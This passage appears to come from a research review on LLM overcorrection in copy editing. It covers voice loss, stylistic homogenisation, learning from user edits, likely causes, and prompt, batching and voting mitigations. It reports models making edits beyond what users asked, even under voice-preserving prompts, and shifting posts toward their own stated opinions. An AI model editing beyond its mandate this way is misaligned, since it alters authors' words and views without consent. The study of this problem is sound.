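The models differed in how much they changed the writing. Van Nuenen measured this with Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The average across the markers was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. In another test, a program matched each rewrite to one of the 300 original stories using only stylistic features. It correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would have been right 0.3% of the time. The starting point also mattered.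 Transcribed oral histories, which sounded more like speech, lost far more of their contractions than written recollections did.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. The individual markers are more informative than this average because it combines two versions of Cohen's d, one based on how much the texts vary and one based on how much the changes vary. Most markers still moved in the same direction as before, but with GPT-5.4 and Claude, contractions became slightly more common instead of less, and sentences became shorter instead of longer.

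Van Nuenen concludes that the instruction limits what models add better than it limits what they remove. The table partly supports this. With the instruction, the models added fewer emotion words and long words, but they removed pronouns and function words at nearly the same rate as before. Contractions are an exception, because the instruction almost completely stopped the models from removing them. A contraction is an obvious sign of an informal voice, whereas few people would think to protect the frequency of "of", so how noticeable a habit is may matter more than whether the model would add or remove it.

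Asking Claude to preserve an author's voice can also lead it to change that voice. One narrator had seen a stranger online change their display name to "disgusting trash", sent them a message, and then felt "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude's voice-preserving version added the sentence "Something inside me shifted" and described the narrator as "genuinely, quietly happy". The original is exuberant and a bit clumsy, while the revision reads like a literary essay. Claude seems to have interpreted the request to preserve the voice as a request to make it more expressive.

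None of the three prompts asked for a copy edit, so the experiment doesn't show how proofreading affects an author's voice. A request to improve or rewrite a story permits new wording, which brings some loss of the author's habits. Under the voice-preserving prompt, that loss was unauthorized, but the models still caused about two-thirds of it.

The type of writing affects which markers of voice change. In the student essays on self-driving cars, Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' general revisions cut pronoun use by 40 to 60%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. An argument can lose most of its "I"s and remain the same argument, unlike a story about the writer's own life. For example, an opinion piece that begins "I don't trust these cars" can easily become one about "public concerns".

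### Making writers more alike

The differences between writers disappear when a model moves everyone toward the same style. If it only made everyone's sentences two words longer, readers could still tell the writers apart. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for this convergence in more than 880,000 texts. They scored the complexity of the writing in each text and measured how much the scores varied between texts.

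Their best-known result, a 21 to 50% fall in that variance, comes from a much smaller experiment. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revise 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. The prompt closest to a copy edit concerned syntax and grammar. Under that prompt, the variance fell by 18 to 25% in five of the six combinations of model and text type. It rose by 23% in the sixth, Llama's revisions of the abstracts, a change on the edge of statistical significance.

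Some of the drop in variance under the grammar prompt may be legitimate, because correcting errors removes some of the differences between writers. A human proofreader would have reduced the variance too, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison. The three models are also several generations old.

Most of the 880,000 texts belong to a separate analysis of Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts published from 2018 onward. The variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although it had already been falling among the abstracts. The monthly share of AI-written text helped predict later variance in the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not in the news articles. The researchers identified AI-written texts with a detector that works best on text written largely by a model, so this analysis provides little evidence about light editing.

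Sourati and colleagues also tested how well programs could predict an author's traits, such as age, gender and personality, from writing that a model had revised. The programs were about six percentage points less accurate on the revised texts than on the originals. However, the researchers trained the programs on unrevised writing, so the programs may have missed information that survived in a different form.

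Individual results need similar caution. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, lists the link between pronoun use and extraversion among those the models weakened. The correlation was only 0.064 in the original texts and fell to 0.055. It was no longer statistically significant, but the drop reflects very little change in how extraverts sound.

### What writers notice

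Writers can notice the loss of their voice and still be happy with the text. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write essays on money and happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 were heavy users, defined as those who let it generate at least 40% of their text. Compared with the people who had no access, heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative, but they were about as satisfied with the result and reported struggling no less with the writing. Their essays were also more likely to take no side on the question.

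The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People who let it write most of an essay may have already cared less about sounding like themselves. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone evaluating an editing tool, because asking users whether they were satisfied would not have revealed this loss.

Writers don't notice some losses of voice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people worked on texts for which they considered personal style important, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some texts alone, and for others they supplied the details and edited a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini until it sounded like them. The researchers compared the texts using style embeddings, which are vectors from a model trained to place texts by the same author close together.

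The participants' edits moved the drafts away from the model's style and toward their own, and brought each text closer to that participant's writing than to other people's. Some participants replaced "assistance" with "help" or shortened a eulogy's flowery praise to "an amazing man". But the edited drafts remained closer to the model's writing, and to one another, than to anything the participants had written alone.

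The participants didn't notice this gap and rated the edited drafts as representing their style just as well as the texts they had written themselves. The embeddings may reflect features that people don't care about, since the scores correlated only weakly (0.24) with the participants' ratings. The comparison was also a little unfair, because each person's unassisted texts were for different tasks, and a eulogy should differ from a wedding toast. Still, writers who start from a model's sentences seem to keep more of them than they realize.

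In copy editing, unlike in this experiment, the author writes first. But an author who gets back a fully rewritten draft is in much the same position as the participants, trying to restore a voice to sentences someone else wrote. It is much safer to start from the author's text and make individual corrections.

### Giving the model samples

When a model writes new sentences for an author, the easiest way to teach it the author's voice is to include some of their writing in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this with the same 400 writers. They had GPT-4.1 summarize a text that the writing model had not seen, then gave that model the summary and five other texts by the same author and asked it to write the piece in the author's style. They then ran four automatic tests on the result, which checked, among other things, whether a program attributed it to the right person and whether a detector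 recognized it as AI writing.

The six models tested, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, matched writers' styles better in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts. This is probably because news and business email follow conventions the models can already reproduce, while a blog depends more on the individual. Adding more samples helped only a little, and the detector still easily identified the results as AI writing. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may imitate style better.

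Preserving an author's voice is much easier when a model corrects a draft than when it writes from a summary, because the draft already contains the author's own sentences. The model can preserve almost all of the voice by leaving correct sentences as they are. It needs to imitate the author only when a repair requires new words, and then the surrounding text is usually the best sample. For example, if an author writes "can't" throughout, a repaired sentence shouldn't contain "cannot".

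### Learning from the author's corrections

Another approach is to learn from how the author changes the model's output. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) frames this as a task called PRELUDE. In each of 200 rounds, a model summarizes a document or writes an email from notes, and a user edits the result to suit their taste. The score for each round is the edit distance between the two versions, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the goal is to minimize the total.

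Their method, CIPHER, keeps a written record of the user's preferences:

1. It finds the earlier documents most similar to the new one.
2. It retrieves the descriptions of the user's preferences stored with those documents, and a language model merges them into one.
3. The model writes the summary or email using that description.
4. The user edits the result.
5. If the user changed more than a set amount, the model writes a new description to explain the edits. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used. It stores the description for later rounds.

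The user can read and correct these descriptions, but could not do so if the preferences existed only in the model's weights. Dividing the reported totals by 200 gives the average number of tokens the user had to change per document.

| How the model chose a style | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One description for all documents, learned in the early rounds | 326 | 123 |
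| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 165 | 42 |
| The user's true preferences, supplied in advance | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced the editing by about a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. For summaries, using one description for all documents was worse than learning nothing, because the user wanted different styles for different documents. Real authors who write chatty emails and sober reports have the same problem, because a profile learned from the emails could seriously damage the reports.

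GPT-4 played the user in these experiments, following preferences such as "bullet points" and "with emojis", which are closer to formatting requests than to a voice. Gao and colleagues also ran a small test with people, who preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best competing method in 11 of 15 comparisons.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) criticized PRELUDE for learning only from edits. A draft influences the user who edits it, so the edits may show what the user will tolerate rather than how they would have written the text themselves. The wedding-vow experiment suggests that this concern is justified. In the paper's version of the task, the user writes each text independently, and the model compares its own attempt with the user's.

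The PROSE method begins with a description of the user's style, writes a text from it, compares the result with the user's own text and revises the description. It repeats this until the two texts match, the description stops changing, or it reaches a set limit. It then breaks the description into separate claims, such as "use alliterations", checks each one against the user's earlier texts, and discards those with too little support. This last step helps preserve voice because it keeps one unusual text from defining the author's style. In tests where a language model again played the user, PROSE scored 33% higher than CIPHER, and combining PROSE with writing samples scored up to 9% higher than using samples alone.

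In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested similar but simpler methods on real people and found little clear benefit. Thirty participants each edited ten AI-written summaries to suit either children or busy managers. The methods had outperformed a model without personalization after one round with simulated users, but with real people, showing the model its previous summaries and the participants' edits brought no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences did help, but only eight people tested it, and they all seemed to be deleting sentences with little rewording.

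The simulated users also edited differently from the real ones. Their summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people. These differences are good reason to distrust results from simulated users. In one case, the model's notes correctly recorded that a participant had shortened a summary significantly but didn't include either length, so later summaries were no shorter. The participants were writing for an assigned audience and not in their own voice, so the study doesn't show whether these methods could learn a real author's voice.

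A copy-editing assistant can probably learn the most about an author's preferences from the edits the author undoes. If it changes "can't" to "cannot" and the author changes it back, the author clearly prefers "can't". The assistant should use what it learns mainly to decide what to leave alone. If it learns that an author likes dashes and starts adding them, those edits are also out of scope, even if they sound like the author.

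### Fine-tuning on one author or on professionals

Developers could also fine-tune a separate model for each author by training it further on that person's writing. Wang and colleagues argue that most people can't supply enough writing for this, and that maintaining a model for every user would cost too much. Gao and colleagues add that fine-tuning can undo safety properties that the developer tested before release. Training only a small set of added parameters for each user lowers the cost but doesn't solve the safety problem. Neither group ran the comparison, so their arguments give reasons to expect problems but don't show that a model trained on one author would imitate that author badly.

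Training can also use the edits that people make to a model's responses. An edited response gives the model a text to imitate and shows that the user preferred it to the original, while the amount of editing indicates how far the original was from what the user wanted. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, proved that methods based on each of these signals have different strengths, depending on the user, the data and the model. On two tasks adapted from PRELUDE, a method that combined all three signals did better than the methods based on a single signal.

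Professional writers' edits are easier to collect, but models learn something different from them. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) describes a classification of edits based on how experienced writers and editors work. The same project collected 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a version edited by an expert. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used most of these pairs to train reward models, which score writing quality. They also trained an editing model to find weak phrases, suggest replacements and combine them into a new paragraph. It produced several versions, and a reward model selected the best. When nine experienced writers judged the results, their preferences agreed with the reward model's 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores differed clearly.

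This is useful for improving a model's own prose. But the experts were editing AI-written drafts, which had no author's voice to protect, and a model trained on their edits learns what good writers in general prefer. That can conflict with what one author wants. Experts commonly object to clichés in AI writing, yet Baumler and colleagues found that some participants added clichés, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives," to make a draft sound more like them. An assistant trained on professional edits might well remove that sentence from a eulogy, even though the mourner wanted to say it. Training a model to make only minimal grammar corrections is a separate problem.

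### Writers who want a more standard style

Not everyone wants to keep the habits that identify them. Someone writing in a second language, for example, may be glad to lose phrases that are grammatical but unidiomatic. Sourati and colleagues point out that employers may favor applications in a conventional, polished style over distinctive ones. They regard this as a threat to fairness, but it also gives an applicant a reason to use an AI assistant. They also note that removing clues to a writer's identity can protect people from surveillance and discrimination.

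The studies of voice provide little evidence of how common this wish is. Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native English speakers for their essay experiment, and van Nuenen did not examine second-language writers separately. Findings about people who missed their own voice may not apply to someone who has spent years trying to sound less foreign.

Making the language more standard doesn't require making the person generic, however. Suppose an applicant writes:

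> I write you for the vacant place of engineer. I am a person who finishes what she starts.

If the applicant has asked to sound like a native speaker, the first sentence should become something like "I am writing to apply for the engineering position." The second sentence is already good English, and it is the only part of the letter that is about her. Replacing it with "I am a results-oriented professional" would make the letter more conventional and much less memorable. If she has asked only for a grammar check, the first sentence needs only the smallest repairs, because errors are not evidence that a writer wants a new style.

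The assistant also needs to know which conventions the writer wants to follow. Baumler and colleagues saw participants change American conventions to British ones and add religious language to eulogies and condolence letters. One participant added a passage from a traditional Church of England eulogy. A Nigerian lawyer writing to colleagues in Lagos may want formal Nigerian English, which a model could mistake for American English with errors.

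## Why models change more than they were asked to

Some explanations of overcorrection have much better support than others. Experiments show that the wording of a request affects how much a model edits, and that comments attached to a draft can lead the model to change the draft's content. Copying mistakes are also well documented, but they probably cause little of the overcorrection in ordinary prose. Pretraining, human ratings and the model's own opinions are plausible causes, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

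### Regenerating the text instead of patching it

A copy editor marks individual changes on a page, but most AI assistants write out the whole text again, one token at a time. Suppose a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that a 500-token text comes back untouched is then:

- 0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

About four in ten texts would contain at least one accidental change. At 5,000 tokens, fewer than one in a hundred would contain none.

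*Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (2026) tested models on reproducing essays while adding tags to mark the parts of each argument. Two older models, GPT-2 and OPT, altered 0.23% and 0.89% of the text. Llama 3 altered 7.2%, though mostly through failures such as malformed tags. Even the lowest of these rates is above 0.1%, so a copying accuracy of 0.999 is not too low an estimate. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training minimizes the average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that any particular long output will be perfect.

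The independence assumption is crude, partly because some tokens are much riskier than others. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the score a model gave the correct next token with the score of the highest-scoring alternative. The gap was usually wide when the model copied correctly, and most mistakes happened where it was narrow. In one case, the model turned "IPv" into "Ipv" while copying a random key. Concentrating the risk in fewer tokens makes an intact copy slightly less likely. If all the risk in the 500-token example fell on a single token, with the same average of half a mistake per text, the chance of an intact copy would be 50%.

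Mistakes tend to cluster, so a document with one mistake is more likely to contain others. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model that compresses a document into vectors and reconstructs it. The model reproduced 67 to 71% of 1,024-token documents word for word. If its mistakes had been independent, more than 99% of the documents would have been within two word edits of the original, but only 84 to 87% were. An ordinary assistant can see the original text, so it should make fewer mistakes, but they may well cluster too, because changing one word affects which words fit after it. For example, a model that has replaced "perks" with "drawbacks" may then change "cons" to fit.

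Repetition also makes text harder for models to copy. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made strings by repeating a short block and then flipping some of the characters at random. Leading models copied the strings exactly less often when more of the repetition survived. The researchers think models find their place by matching the surrounding text, so a repeated passage can make them continue from the wrong place. Few essays are this repetitive, but a contract with several nearly identical clauses might cause a milder version of the problem.

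Accidents of this kind don't explain most overcorrection. When Llama changed more than the spacing in learners' sentences, most of its changes were necessary corrections, and random slips would not improve a text so reliably. Karpo and Chernodub (2026) also found, in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, that Qwen3-8B left 44% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 81% in batches of 120. If the changes were slips that happened at a fixed rate, the number per sentence would not depend on batch size.

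If regeneration were the main cause, systems that patch a text should overcorrect much less than systems that rewrite it, but the evidence that they do is weak. Zeng, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Grammatical Error Correction Based on Language Proficiency*, compared GPT-3.5 with two older systems trained for the task. T5, which regenerates each sentence, made 1,712 edits that were not in the reference corrections, and GECToR, which only tags words for correction, made 1,298. Even with four examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 made 6,622 such edits, and it got only slightly more corrections right than T5.

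*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison between two kinds of small model trained on the same editing examples. One, the cursor model, moves through a draft inserting and deleting tokens, so it never has to copy unchanged text. The other, the rewriter, produces the whole text again. The cursor model scored higher on a mixture of grammar correction, paraphrasing and removing bias. But the rewriter was better at correcting grammar and left correct text alone more often, so making local edits evidently doesn't prevent overcorrection by itself. The models had at most 300 million parameters and different starting weights, so the result may not apply to large assistants.

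Some unnecessary edits look accidental. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, had one model correct the same text several times and kept only the edits that recurred often enough. This reduced overcorrection, so some unnecessary edits must vary from one attempt to the next. That variation doesn't explain the unnecessary edits a model makes every time.

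### A preference for probable wording

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. When it later copies a draft, it may replace the author's word with one that appears more often in that position. This would explain why chatbots replaced "mineral constituents", a correct but uncommon term, with "minerals". Staruch and colleagues attribute overcorrection to this training goal, combined with the flexibility that models gain from learning to follow instructions, but they did not test the explanation directly.

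One example in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that pretraining alone can teach a model to tidy text. The researchers prompted models of different sizes with the beginning of a passage from their training data. The smallest model reproduced a typo in the passage, while the larger ones tried to fix it. None of these models had learned from human ratings. However, a single typo is weak evidence, and the models were reciting from memory rather than copying a draft in the prompt.

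*Encode Errors* (2026) also reports that larger models tend to correct too much, which raises recall but lowers precision. Larger models may have learned normal wording better, which would make them more likely to change unusual wording. But they may also be correcting real errors that the annotators missed, which would lower their measured precision too.

A better test would give models correct sentences that differ in how common their phrasing is, and ask the models to proofread them. If the models changed common phrases as often as rare ones, pretraining would be a poor explanation.

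### What human ratings reward

After pretraining, developers usually train an assistant on people's preferences. Raters compare or score responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses that would score well, often using a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings. Raters seldom know the author of a text, so they can't tell whether an odd phrase was deliberate. They may also prefer a polished paragraph to one with only three commas corrected.

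There is good evidence that raters like conventional text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, treated each rating as the sum of three parts:

- Rating = true quality + α × log(probability of the response) + noise

The probability comes from a base model, which has had only pretraining. A positive α means that raters favor typical wording even when it is no better. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct, then checked which response the raters had found more helpful overall. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

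*Verbalized Sampling* then shows mathematically how training can magnify this bias. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the model close to its starting point. Among responses of equal true quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's raised to the power γ, where:

- γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model mildly favors a common phrase over an unusual one, by 3 to 1. The trained model favors it by 9 to 1 if γ is 2, and by 27 to 1 if γ is 3.

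Applying this to copy editing requires two further assumptions. The first is that raters consider the author's phrase and its replacement equally good, although for a proofreading request they should prefer the author's phrase unless it contains an error. The second is that the base model assigns the replacement a higher probability. Its probabilities depend on the prompt, and for a proofreading request it may already assign a high probability to text that matches the draft almost word for word. In that case, the same mathematics makes exact copying *more* likely.

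Raters' working conditions could make matters worse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that they judge a response with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever stands out. A rater can see polish at a glance but has to compare the edit with the draft to notice a reversed claim. Asking the writers themselves might not help much, since heavy users of a writing assistant can be satisfied with text that no longer sounds like them.

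Reward models have biases of their own. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people, GPT-4 and open-source preference models all favored certain formats. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger than people's, and it favored emojis when people didn't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of superficial features correlated at 0.36 with preference models' choices but at −0.12 with human choices. Some of the bias toward embellishment therefore seems to arise when a model learns from the ratings, so better-informed raters would solve only part of the problem.

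Models often give less varied responses after tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work in which training on example answers preserved variety, but a common method of preference training reduced it. After preference training, a model's answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in one test.

It is less clear that raters are to blame for the loss of variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. In its analysis, this penalty leads the model to give too much weight to majority opinions. Variety can also fall without any ratings. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained small models on samples from an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. Most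 models produced less varied text than the language itself, although those trained on the least data could be too varied.

A loss of variety is weak evidence about editing, because a model that returned every correct text unchanged would show no variety at all. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest a more direct connection between training for approval and overreach. In the self-driving-car essays, the models' revisions used more emotional words, both positive and negative, and more analytical language. The researchers think training for approval may favor broadly persuasive text, which they compare to clickbait, but they did not compare models with and without preference training.

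The best test of whether human ratings cause unneeded edits would be to give error-free drafts to the same model before and after preference training. If the edit rate stayed the same, the ratings would not be the cause, even if they affect jokes and stories.

### No clear definition of an error

A model asked to "fix errors" could apply the rules in a basic grammar book, a publisher's style guide or its own standard for good prose. Human annotators often disagree about clarity and style, so a model can't learn a single boundary between errors and style choices from their corrections.

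An experiment by Karpo and Chernodub shows that wording matters. They asked seven models to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, then repeated the request with instructions to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase. The stricter prompt raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of the models and made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6. The models and sentences were the same in both conditions, so the prompt must have caused the change.

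However, the stricter prompt also lowered recall by 6 to 22 points. The models made fewer unnecessary edits but also fixed fewer real errors, so the instruction seems to have made them more cautious in general without making them much better at recognizing errors. If they had only misunderstood the task, they would have stopped making unnecessary edits and kept fixing real errors.

An unclear request is one cause of overcorrection, but not the only one. Adding a list of error types to a prompt with worked examples helped only two of the seven models. If vagueness were the only cause, spelling out the permitted corrections should have solved the problem for any model that can follow the list.

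### Comments that compete with the request

A model responds to everything in its prompt, including material the user meant only as background. If a draft comes with a teacher's comment that the argument needs more evidence, the model may add evidence even though the user asked only for a grammar check.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that attaching an expert's comments to a grammar request roughly tripled the change in two models' edits. The essays and the request stayed the same, so the comments must have caused the increase. But comments don't always make a model change more. When the request was for a general revision, emotional language shifted more without the comments. With such an open request, specific advice may give the model something to do other than make the whole essay more emotional.

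Extra text doesn't necessarily increase editing. In the batching experiment, the models received each sentence with up to 119 others and edited it less. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that the models had less attention left for optional improvements, though they did not test this. Staying within scope seems to depend on whether the extra text contains requests for changes. If comments on a different essay had the same effect as relevant ones, competition between instructions would be the wrong explanation.

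The same thing could happen without any comments from a teacher. A company might give its assistant a standing instruction to make writing engaging, and a user might then ask it to check the spelling. The standing instruction would probably affect the edits, but the experiment with student essays doesn't show how much.

### The model's own opinions

When a model rewrites a sentence about a disputed subject, it may choose words that fit its own view. In the experiment with social media posts, the models' stated opinions correlated moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. This correlation makes it plausible that the models' opinions influenced their edits, but doesn't establish it.

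A model's stated opinions and its edits could come from the same training text. If most of the posts about feminism in that text are supportive, the model will tend to write a supportive statement when asked for its view, and it will also assign higher probability to supportive wording when it edits. The opinion and the edits would then both result from the model's preference for probable wording, and the opinion would not be a separate cause of the edits.

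A tendency toward balance is another possible explanation for the edits to the self-driving-car essays. The models mostly moved these essays toward support for the cars, but GPT-5 mini also toned down a supporter's essay, which seems to fit that tendency better than an opinion about cars.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of a model to hold opposite opinions and having both edit the same posts. If both copies shifted the posts in the same direction, their opinions could not be the cause.

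### Which writers get the most unnecessary edits

Zeng and colleagues compared overcorrection across writers' levels of English and concluded that it occurred mainly in advanced learners' work. The table shows their results for GPT-3.5 with no examples in its prompt, and T5's unmatched edits (false positives).

| Writers' level | Corrections in the reference | GPT-3.5's unmatched edits | GPT-3.5's precision | T5's unmatched edits |
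|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2,943 | 3,770 | 24% | 741 |
| Intermediate | 2,496 | 4,693 | 17% | 620 |
| Advanced | 1,084 | 4,183 | 9% | 351 |

GPT-3.5's precision fell sharply for the advanced writers, mainly because they had made far fewer errors. It fixed 38% of those errors, compared with 41% of the beginners', and made only slightly more unmatched edits. If the advanced texts had contained as many errors as the beginners' texts, the same fix rate and number of unmatched edits would have given a precision of about 21%, close to the beginners' 24%.

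GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have edited good and bad writing about equally heavily. T5, which was trained on human corrections, made fewer than half as many unmatched edits to the advanced texts as to the beginners' texts. These counts don't adjust for the amount of text at each level, but both systems corrected the same collection, so differences in the amount of text can't explain why only T5's count was lower for the advanced texts.

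GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures are not reliable estimates for current assistants. Karpo and Chernodub tested much newer models, but only on learners' essays, and they say it is unclear whether their methods would work as well in professional editing. If current models still edit good writing as heavily as poor writing, experienced authors will get the highest proportion of unnecessary changes. Those authors are also better able to recognize these changes, whereas a beginner may assume that every change corrects a mistake and accept it.

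## Instructions and decoding methods that limit edits

Anyone using an assistant can reword the request, and a developer can also change how many sentences the model receives at once or combine several of its answers. These methods can reduce unnecessary edits without retraining the model, but they usually leave more real errors in the text.

### Rules, examples and error types

Researchers have long tried to get minimal edits by instructing models to make them. In *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*, Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024) tested ten models with prompts ranging from a single sentence to a detailed set of prohibitions. No prompt was best for every model, and adding worked examples did not always help.

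Karpo and Chernodub repeated the test with newer models on 4,384 sentences from the BEA-2019 collection, most written by learners of English and some by native-speaking students. They started with the plain request and the minimal-edit rule discussed earlier, then added eight corrected examples, a list of the 25 ERRANT error types, or both.

The rule lowered recall in all seven models. The table shows the results of each stage for Claude Opus 4.6, with scores out of 100. The last two columns convert these scores into edits per 100 corrections in the reference.

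| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Edits that match the reference | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 | 51 | 38 |
| Minimal-edit rule | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 | 31 | 13 |
| Rule and error types | 67.9 | 33.9 | 56.6 | 34 | 16 |
| Rule and examples | 66.1 | 40.6 | 58.8 | 41 | 21 |
| Rule, examples and error types | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 | 41 | 21 |

The rule removed about 45 edits, including 20 corrections the annotators had also made. F0.5 hardly changed because the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. But an author would notice a big difference, because the stricter prompt leaves 13 questionable edits to find instead of 38. Whether that is worth 20 missed corrections depends on whether someone else will proofread the text.

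The examples restored about half of the lost corrections and eight of the other edits. Two of the eight examples needed no correction, which shows the model that returning a sentence unchanged is acceptable. The examples came straight from the training data and vary in quality. One "correction" reads "than say saying something stupid".

The list of 25 error types, which helped only two of the models, excludes almost no edits, although it was meant to rule out any edit outside those types. The types come from ERRANT, whose categories exist to label any edit a system might make. They include wrong choices of noun, verb and adjective, and an "other" type for errors that need "minimal paraphrasing". Replacing a plain verb with a grander one could therefore count as correcting a verb choice. A list written to limit edits would need to leave out some kinds of edit.

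### Tuning the prompt to the model

Karpo and Chernodub then had Claude Opus 4.6 refine the prompt for four of the models, with occasional guidance from a researcher. In each round, Claude looked for the error types that caused the most trouble, read some of the sentences involved and proposed one change. They kept the change only if the overall F0.5 rose and the scores for the targeted error type moved in the predicted direction. They went through about a hundred candidate prompts per model.

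The final prompt for Gemini 3 Flash replaced the 25 error types with a list of things to fix, which left out most questions of word choice, and a short list of things to leave alone. It also included a statement that every unnecessary edit is a mistake. With this prompt and 15 sentences per request, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.32 on the BEA-2019 test set, compared with about 56.5 with the plain request and one sentence at a time. The record for a single fine-tuned model is 78.70.

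These test scores are much higher than those in the table, but the difference is weak evidence about the prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.5 on the development sentences and 75.1 on the test sentences with the same prompt and the same number of sentences per request. The test sentences probably have more reference versions for an edit to match.

Tuning can also fit a prompt to the annotators' house style. The prompt tuned for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes an instruction to insert a comma after an introductory clause or phrase, such as after "younger" in "When I was younger I used to say". This matches the BEA-2019 references, but many careful writers omit the comma, and the rule would overcorrect their text every few paragraphs.

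A prompt tuned for one model also may not suit another. An instruction to leave doubtful cases alone works only if the model is confident about clear cases. When Qwen3-8B was given the Gemini prompt, its recall fell to under 7%, so it left nearly every error in place.

### Several sentences per request

Karpo and Chernodub originally sent sentences in batches to save time and money, and did not expect this to reduce editing. The table compares single sentences with batches of 120, both sent with the prompt that contains the rule, examples and error types.

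| Model | Word changes per 100 words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 → 1.6 | 55 → 66 | 33 → 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.9 → 5.8 | 55 → 64 | 44 → 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.8 → 5.8 | 58 → 66 | 48 → 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9 → 6.0 | 59 → 65 | 52 → 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.1 → 5.6 | 67 → 69 | 41 → 39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.5 → 9.8 | 55 → 53 | 53 → 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0 → 6.5 | 63 → 64 | 36 → 41 |

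Batching reduced editing in five of the seven models. As with the minimal-edit rule, the models also fixed fewer real errors, so a moderate batch size usually worked best. The best size was 15 sentences for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's F0.5 at its best size was 0.8 to 3.8 points higher than with single sentences.

Karpo and Chernodub call their untested explanation "attention dilution". A model distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens in its context, so when the context contains 120 sentences, less may be left for optional polishing. This does not easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which received equally long inputs, did not edit less.

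Another possibility is that a model imitates its own output, so that once it has returned several sentences with few changes, it continues in the same way. Karpo and Chernodub suggest padding a single sentence with others and discarding the extra corrections. A variant in which the model does not have to return the extra sentences could distinguish between the two explanations. If padding still reduced edits, imitation could not be the cause.

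A user who pastes in a whole page is already sending 20 to 40 sentences, which may help. But the batches in the experiment were numbered lists of unrelated sentences, each corrected on its own. In connected prose, the model can also "improve" how one sentence leads to the next.

### Voting on edits

Edit-level majority voting works on the model's answers and leaves the prompt alone. Goto and colleagues reasoned that a missing article has one obvious repair, while there are many ways to make a sentence more elegant. If a model corrects the same sentence several times with some randomness, the necessary edits should therefore recur more often than the optional ones. The method has four steps:

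1. Sample several corrections of the same text.
2. Compare each one with the original and extract its edits, using a tool such as ERRANT.
3. Count how many samples contain each edit, and discard those below a threshold.
4. Apply the remaining edits to the original text.

Suppose the sentence is "Our results suggests that the new timetable may reduce abscences", and a model returns these five corrections:

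- Our results suggest that the new timetable can reduce absences.
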